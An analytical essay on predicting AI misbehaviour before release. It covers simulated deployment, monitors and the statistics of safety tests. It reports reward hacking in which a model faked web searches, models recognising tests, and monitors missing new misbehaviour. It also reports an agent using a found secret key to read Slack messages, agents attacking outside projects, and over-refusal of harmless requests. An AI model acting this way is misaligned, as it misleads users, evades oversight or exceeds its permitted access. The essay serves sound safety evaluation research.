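Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. People were already using GPT-5.4 by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. These are some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

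| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

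Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. OpenAI puts more weight on the behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. There were also 11 of these, and the simulation was closer on eight. This selection favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor on all of them, and nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change. On the nine more stable behaviours, the simulation was closer on three. Still, the simulation can be useful even if its average accuracy is no better, because a forecast of no change can never warn a developer about a problem.

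The simulation did better than OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong involved extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't show a change even when the real rate rose or fell severalfold. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

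Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find out where the errors came from. The replay didn't reproduce the real rates, as a perfect simulation would have, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. They suspect it arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

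### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking* and classifies it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT across the four releases.

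OpenAI did not catch the behaviour this way before release. The researchers later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have exposed the behaviour. This is limited evidence, as they acknowledge, because it is a single case and the behaviour was common. It had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour the study measured in GPT-5.1.

Narrower tests missed the fake web searches because each test checks for a problem someone has already thought of, and nobody had written one for this. A harassment test, for example, uses prompts likely to provoke harassment and a grader that checks for it. Reading older models' logs wouldn't have helped either, since the behaviour was new. The replay could expose it because GPT-5.1 wrote fresh replies to a wide range of everyday requests, and the audit wasn't limited to a fixed list of faults.

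The behaviour was harder to measure than to find, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next generation of models, reported no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed the simulation considerably by then, but a count of zero is only moderately reassuring after such a large error.

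### The smallest rate a sample can measure

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. This limit matches the sample sizes, since a behaviour occurring at that rate would appear about once in 200,000 replayed conversations.

| True rate | Expected cases in 200,000 replies | Chance of seeing none | Cases per billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
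| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | almost zero | 100,000 |
| 1 in 67,000 | 3 | 5% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 37% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 | 82% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 98% | 100 |

Observing a single case still leaves the rate very uncertain. With one case in 200,000 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 8 million to 1 in 36,000.

A service that handles a billion messages a day could therefore have up to 5,000 cases a day of a behaviour that the simulation can't reliably measure. That would matter little if the behaviour were asking for needless confirmation, but a great deal if it were giving usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

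The limit is higher for behaviours that nobody is tracking, because an audit has to notice a pattern. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new behaviours. If the audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, as they assumed, this result rules out new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, or 29,000 per billion messages.

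Replaying ten times as many conversations lowers the limit tenfold but costs ten times as much. Williams and colleagues also suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, much as in importance sampling. If every failure occurred in a topic that makes up 0.1% of traffic, replaying 200,000 conversations on that topic would lower the limit to 1 in 200 million messages overall, but someone would first have to suspect that topic.

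### Old conversations, imitation tools and an AI grader

The replayed conversations contain the old model's replies, and the new model writes only one more, so a replay may never reach the point where a new model would have gradually led a user somewhere harmful over 20 messages. Early experiments with several new replies per conversation didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, and the old model's influence seems to have caused only modest errors in these releases. That influence could matter more when a model has new abilities and people start asking it for different things. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week for the same model, typically by more than they differed between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions, but the variation still suggests using the most recent conversations available.

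Replays are harder when a model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. In a test on its employees' coding sessions, an AI judge had to tell a real session from a simulated one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

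Realism matters partly because models may behave better when they recognize a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional test cases. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer Astra model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

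Comparing forecasts with real rates can't reveal what the grader misses, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the "actual" rate. If it misses every case of some kind of deception, that kind counts as zero in both, and the forecast looks perfect. Graders for deception also depend on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour less often than earlier models' did.

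OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how well a monitor detects misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI deleted the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave at least a 2 to 95% of the cases previously rated 3, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half of them. Most of these cases would have been rated as suspicious without reaching a human reviewer.

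### What outsiders can do

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the grader, as an outside tester would have to, made the results only slightly worse.

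Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat prompts triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did. But for six behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking, the prediction errors were on average about 37 times larger than for other behaviours. Few people used chatbots for such work when WildChat was collected.

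Public prompts also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit for high-stakes misbehaviour, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest this may be because both rankings mostly reflect common, minor faults. If so, a good place in either ranking is weak evidence that a model avoids rare, severe failures.

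### Forecasts for later models

A forecast registered before release is valuable because anyone can hold the developer to it, but OpenAI has not managed this consistently. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and called the method experimental. In July, it wrote that it could not fairly check them because it had since changed the simulation so much.

The simulation predicted that 0.07% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would contain disallowed sexual content, 40% more than the 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and that harmful replies on mental health would fall by about 40%. OpenAI judged that this did not materially change the model's risk. It tested each change at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

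The main safety and alignment chapters of the Astra card include a simulation of employees' coding work but no simulation of ChatGPT conversations. Across 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one flagged reply, Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without permission. Flags for searching for credentials became more common, even though the total number of flags fell.

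### A correct rate can still hide a region

GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. Few users have such beliefs, so the risk to those who do must be much higher. At this overall rate, 5.2% of the replies they get are harmful if they send one message in 1,000, but 0.52% are if they send one in 100. A new model could also be worse for them and better for other people without changing the overall rate.

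Williams and colleagues break their results down by behaviour and by week, but not by user or topic. Removing identifying details makes a breakdown by user difficult, but a model could label the topics from the text. If one message in 1,000 came from the group in this example, a sample of 200,000 would contain about 200 of them and perhaps ten harmful replies. That would put the group's rate between about 2% and 9%, a rough range but far more informative than 5.2 per 100,000. For a group that sends one message in 100,000, the sample would contain only about two of its messages.

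For GPT-5.5, OpenAI grouped the flagged coding sessions by what the user was doing and what the model did wrong, and the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Much of the difference from GPT-5.4 came from a few behaviors, such as treating existing work as the model's own or making changes when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI replayed the same sessions with both models, so the comparison between them is fair. But the groups don't show how often the model fails in a given situation, because they leave out the sessions that weren't flagged.

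Replays also can't measure how a model behaves in situations that rarely appear in the logs. The monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's replayed tasks as severe. The UK's AI Security Institute instead gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in two of 500. Astra often suspected that these environments were simulated, so it might behave differently on real systems.

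## Applying spatial scores to language model safety tests

Meteorologists already use spatial scores on AI weather models, as Loveday and Hertneky did with GraphCast, but no published work seems to apply them to safety tests of language models. The closest work maps failures. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) sorts prompts into a grid and marks the cells where a model's replies depart from safe behaviour by more than a set amount. For Llama-3-8B, 94% of the cells with data exceeded the threshold of 0.5. For GPT-5-Mini none did, but its mean score was 0.47, so a slightly lower threshold could have produced a very different map. Nobody has tested rainfall scores on such maps, so the best way to see what would carry over is to work through examples with invented numbers.

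### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose a tester sends the same 10,000 prompts to two chatbots, and each gives a dangerous reply to 20 of them. The tester then sorts the prompts into 250 groups of 40 similar ones, which correspond to the neighbourhoods in the Fractions Skill Score (FSS). One chatbot's failures fall in 20 different groups, while the other's all fall in one.

| | Scattered failures | Clustered failures |
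|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Groups with a failure | 20 | 1 |
| Highest local rate | 2.5% | 50% |
| Mean rate of the five worst groups | 2.5% | 10% |

The simplest local failure score is the highest failure rate in any group. Small groups often have high rates by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain this cluster. If 20 failures fell at random among the 10,000 prompts, the probability that any group had three or more would be under 2%.

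The clustered model isn't obviously worse. If all 250 groups are equally common in real use and all the failures are equally harmful, the two models do the same total harm. The clustered model concentrates that harm on people who ask about one subject, who get a dangerous reply half the time. But a developer who knows about the cluster can remove every known failure by blocking that group, which means refusing only 0.4% of prompts. There is no equally easy fix for the scattered failures. A local score is therefore most valuable before release, when the developer can still act on it.

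Local scores also need far more data. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1% in every group takes about 300 prompts per group with no failures, or 75,000 prompts across all 250 groups.

Some evidence suggests that the average already carries much of this information. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between a model's average error rate and the number of separate failure clusters an automated search found in it. But the search may find more clusters just because there are more errors to group, and the number of clusters doesn't show how bad the worst one is.

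### Group size

The difference between the two chatbots depends on group size. The table assumes that the scattered failures are as far apart as possible and that the clustered failures fill two groups when the groups have ten prompts.

| Prompts per group | Highest local rate, scattered | Highest local rate, clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 5% |
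| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At either extreme of group size, the two models look the same. The right size in between depends on how large the failing region is, which the tester usually doesn't know. Fixed groups can also split a failing region so that neither part looks alarming.

Epidemiologists have a method for this problem. *Semantic Scan* (2016), a paper on detecting local events in streams of text, describes the *spatial scan statistic*, which public health researchers use to look for clusters of disease. It draws circles of many sizes around every location and looks for the one whose count is hardest to explain by the normal rate. For rare events, a common way to score a circle with *C* cases where *B* were expected, when *C* is above *B*, is

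$$C \ln\frac{C}{B} - (C - B).$$

In the example, a circle of 40 prompts would be expected to contain 0.08 failures. It scores 90.5 if it contains 20 failures and 1.6 if it contains one. A circle of 400 prompts around the same 20 failures scores 45.2, so the method would pick the smaller circle without anyone choosing the size in advance. Because the method tries so many circles, some will score highly by chance. The tester can allow for this by shuffling the failures among the prompts many times and recording the highest score from each shuffle for comparison.

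### Severity and prevalence

So far every failure has counted equally. Suppose the scattered failures are instructions for making a poison and the clustered ones are insults. The clustered model has 20 times as many failures in its worst group, so it still has the worse local score unless one set of poison instructions counts for more than 20 insults. Someone has to decide how many insults one set counts for, and most test makers avoid doing so. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

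They propose weighting by prevalence, which means multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often people make such requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, with request rates from the public chat collection WildChat, the formula gives:

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per 100,000 queries | Unrefused per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1.1 |
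| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

The last two rows of the final column differ from the published table, which gives 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. Those values don't follow from the formula and would reverse the order of the two categories.

Prevalence weights are useful for estimating total harm, but they hide failures in rare categories, which local scores are meant to reveal. A self-harm failure would have to count about 820 times as much as a sexual one before self-harm contributed more to the total. The people who send those 50 messages may be in great danger, yet the model's failure rate on them could double with almost no effect on the total. Reporting the local rate, the prevalence and the severity weight separately is safer.

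### Credit for a close prediction, blame for a close call

Rainfall scores reward closeness because they grade a forecast. A safety team might make a forecast of its own by predicting where a new model will fail, so that testers know where to look. Suppose ten groups of prompts lie in a row, in order of similarity, and the team predicts a failure in group 4. The model fails in group 5 instead. With a neighbourhood three groups wide, the prediction has an FSS of 0.67, the same as for rain one cell out of place. It deserves that credit, because anyone who tested around group 4 would have found the failure. (The team could also raise its score by predicting too many failures, the flaw that Antonio found in rainfall scoring, so the tester should limit how many groups it may name.)

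The same number is worse than useless as a grade for the model:

| Where the model fails | FSS of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Group 4, as predicted | 1.00 |
| Group 5 | 0.67 |
| Nowhere | 0 |

A leaderboard that ranked models by this score would put the safe model last. The score measures how well the team predicted the failures, and any failure the team predicts in a model that has none counts as an error.

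A subtler version of the mistake treats a chatbot's refusals as a forecast of which requests are harmful. Suppose only the request in group 4 is harmful, but the chatbot answers it and refuses the harmless one in group 5. Comparing the map of refusals with the map of harmful requests again gives an FSS of 0.67, although the chatbot handled both requests wrongly. Counting two errors is unfair to a forecast that puts one storm in the wrong place, but the chatbot made two separate errors by giving one person dangerous instructions and turning another away.

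When evaluators grade the system itself, they should count closeness to failure against it. A chatbot that refuses every harmful request in a test still came close to failing if it had a high elicitation probability on some of them.

A near miss can also show that a safeguard worked. If an AI agent tries to delete a hospital's records and a monitor blocks the command, the event counts against the agent and in favour of the monitor. The evidence about the whole system is mixed, and how to interpret it depends on how often the monitor would miss such a command.

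### Near misses in AI incident reports

Incident reporting schemes differ on whether they include events that caused no harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" as well as harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, distinguishes AI incidents, which have led to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The term "hazard" covers both a car that narrowly missed a child and a fault that nobody has yet triggered.

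Legal duties to report are narrower. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's 2025 law on frontier models also defines most "critical safety incidents" by the harm done. The exception is effectively a near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

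Under these definitions, a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would probably qualify for the database and as an OECD hazard, but not as a serious incident in the EU. None of the definitions sets a numerical threshold like the ones in seconds that traffic researchers use, so two companies with identical systems could report very different numbers of near misses.

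### How far apart are two prompts?

The main obstacle to using spatial scores in these tests is that there is no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts. Prompts with nearly the same wording can carry very different risks, such as a question about how much of a painkiller is safe and one about how much is lethal. A local score means little unless prompts that count as neighbours tend to fail together.

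Topic labels are the simplest way to measure how close prompts are to each other. The safety benchmark AIRBench, for example, sorts its prompts into risk categories drawn from policies. A tester can fix such labels in advance and explain them easily. But all prompts in a category count as equally close, however different they are, and a list of categories doesn't show which categories are similar.

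A text embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, so the distance between any two prompts can be measured. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested whether this distance is informative about failures. They gave two small models each of 5,694 AIRBench prompts five times, then 150 times in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe replies was almost the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that had passed all five tries, 790 failed at least once in the longer run.

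They then tried to pick out those hidden failures using only the short run. The table shows how many hidden failures the top-ranked 10% of prompts contained, relative to a random 10%:

| Ranking method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Most failing prompts among the 20 nearest | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Trained classifier using embeddings and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |

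Failures cluster by this distance, but only loosely. Even with the trained classifier, the top 10% contained only a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures and a fifth of Gemma's. For Gemma, ranking by length did almost as well as ranking by neighbours. The automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 replies. Some hidden failures may therefore be the judge's errors, and similar prompts may well lead to similar errors.

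Embeddings mostly capture the topic of a prompt. In *PROMPT2BOX*, Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) point out that embeddings place a request for a romantic story close to a request for a romantic adventure story about a robot, which is more specific and harder to write well. If a model fails at the second, a tester may wrongly conclude that it is bad at writing romance. The researchers instead represent each prompt as a box, with the boxes of specific prompts inside those of general ones. They trained the network that produces these boxes partly on prompts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten in increasingly general forms.

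One experiment used the average score on the five most similar prompts to predict how well 17 language models would answer a new one. Compared with a random baseline, ordinary embeddings reduced the error by 12–15% and the boxes reduced it by 15–19%, depending on the training data. The two did about equally well when neither had been trained on examples of general and specific texts. Even with the best boxes, most of the error remained. The scores also measured the general quality of answers, so a distance that predicts them might not predict which answers are dangerous.

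Rainfall research shows how a learned measure can be trained and tested. In *A self-supervised precipitation forecast verification based on contrastive learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved, resized or intensified the rain in thousands of rain maps by known amounts. They then trained a network to give more heavily altered maps lower similarity scores. To test the network, they had 36 forecasters rank three forecasts in each of seven cases. The network's rankings differed from the forecasters' by four places in total, compared with eight for the critical success index and 14 or 16 for the FSS, depending on the width.

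There were only seven cases, and the FSS used two standard widths not tuned to the task. Still, it did worse here than the point-by-point score it was meant to improve on, which is a reason to avoid applying a neighbourhood score's default settings in a new field.

The training method doesn't transfer easily either. Researchers can shift a rain map by 50 km, but they have no known way to make a prompt exactly twice as dangerous. Rewriting prompts in more general forms ranks them by how specific they are, not by how dangerous they are. A developer could instead train the distance measure on which prompts a model fails together, but its distances might not hold for the next model. The measure would also tend to put known failures close together, so the tester would have to check for clusters using failures left out of the training.

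Distance works best where inputs have natural settings to adjust. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied world models, which predict the result of an action so that a robot or other agent can plan. In one simulated task, an agent pushes a block to a goal, and each input consists of settings such as the starting positions. Two inputs are a distance of one apart if they differ by one grid step in a single setting.

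After a search for inputs with very bad predictions, one experiment used fresh random seeds to test the inputs one step away from the eight worst. The average error score was 1.25 near those eight, compared with 0.61 near middling inputs and 0.55 near random ones. These failures therefore occupy regions rather than isolated points.

A tester could build something similar for chatbots from prompt templates, changing one element at a time, such as the substance, the amount or the stated purpose. The regions may be much rougher, though. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning often altered the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Before using any neighbourhood score, a tester should therefore plot how often two prompts fail together against the distance between them. The widest useful neighbourhood extends to the distance at which that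 rate falls to the average for random pairs. If the rate is no higher than that average even for the closest pairs, there is no clustering for a spatial score to measure.

### Worst-k means, caps and hard gates

Some current tests limit how much averaging can hide bad results, without using distance. Shi and colleagues run each input in their search eight times and score it by the mean error of the worst four runs, a *worst-k mean* with *k* = 4. One bad run then counts twice as much as it would in an ordinary mean, but less than it would if only the worst run counted.

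Another approach is to cap the average. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a program that checks whether AI agents followed their instructions. It gives an agent's run several scores $S_i$ from 0 to 100, with weights $w_i$, and calls some of the checks critical. The final score is

$$\min\left(\text{lowest critical score},\ \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right).$$

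Suppose a run has two critical checks with weight 3, two important ones with weight 2 and three minor ones with weight 1. If one critical check scores 40 and everything else scores 100, the weighted mean is 86 but the final score is 40.

The cap is sensible only if the critical checks are well chosen. In one airline task, an agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, but its score was capped at 85 because four remarks were too subjective or polite. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping rules can also penalize one mistake twice. The double penalty in rainfall scores comes from distance instead.

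Capping the score of each run doesn't prevent the average over runs from hiding a failure. With 140 runs per model, one run that scores 0 instead of 100 lowers the model's average by 0.7 points. Of the three models tested, o4-mini had the highest average (62.9), but it was the only one that skipped a required identity check before changing a customer's account. It did this seven times.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for AI advice to operators of industrial plants, goes further. A proposed action has to pass five hard gates, which cover matters such as evidence, authority and physical consequences. An action that fails any gate gets no score and is left out of the ranking, so a dangerous proposal can't make up for its danger by being useful. But ranking only the actions that pass could make a model look good even if nearly all its proposals fail, so readers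 also need to know what share passed.

### Pairs on either side of a limit

A test can also check directly whether a model can tell a safe case from a very similar dangerous one. Yang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *BoardSafety*, asked six small language models whether operations were safe for particular circuit boards. In some pairs of questions, a value such as the voltage was 95% of the manufacturer's limit in one and 105% in the other. Other pairs kept the setup the same and changed the board. A 9-volt supply is fine for an Arduino Due but too much for an Arduino MKR WiFi 1010.

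Gemma-3-12B did best when its prompt included the manufacturers' rules, answering 69% of all questions correctly. It answered 63% of the near-limit questions correctly, but got both questions right in only four of the 15 pairs, about as many as random guessing would. Giving credit only for complete pairs exposes this. It also gives no credit to a model that always answers "unsafe", since that model gets exactly one question right in each pair.

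Rainfall scores give credit for predictions that are close to correct, but these pairs show that closeness does not always deserve credit. A model that predicts failure at 105% of the limit deserves some credit if the failure occurs at 110%, but a model that approves 105% because 95% would have been safe deserves none.

### Refusing everything

Always answering "unsafe" was right for 48.3% of all questions, and only four of the 24 combinations of model and prompt in *BoardSafety* did clearly better. On a test of only harmful requests, the same strategy would always be right. As with the forecaster's dilemma, the remedy is to include harmless cases too.

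Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones:

| Chatbot | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Refuses freely | 99 | 270 | 0.69 |
| Refuses selectively | 95 | 18 | 0.93 |

A test using only harmful requests would rank the three in the order shown. Peirce's score, which is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, reverses that order.

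The right order depends on the harm. If answering one harmful request is as bad as refusing *K* harmless ones, the selective chatbot is best when *K* is below 63, the one that refuses freely is best between 63 and 630, and refusing everything is best above 630. A value above 630 would be far too high for requests for rude jokes but reasonable for nerve agent recipes, so a developer should choose *K* separately for each group of prompts.

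The *BoardSafety* results show why safety tests should report both kinds of error. When the models got the manufacturers' rules and had to reason in set steps, they approved 25% of unsafe operations, down from 66%, but rejected 48% of safe ones, up from 35%. Reporting only the first change would make the models look much safer, while reporting only the second could make them look merely more cautious. The share of unsafe operations not approved minus the share of safe ones rejected rose from about −2 points to 27, so the models had become better at telling the two apart.

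Allowing an answer between yes and no may be part of the remedy. *ADMITBench* accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the decision belongs to someone else. In *BoardSafety*, models could answer that they had too little information. This was the correct answer to 41 of the 298 questions, but even Gemma-3-12B recognized only eight of those.
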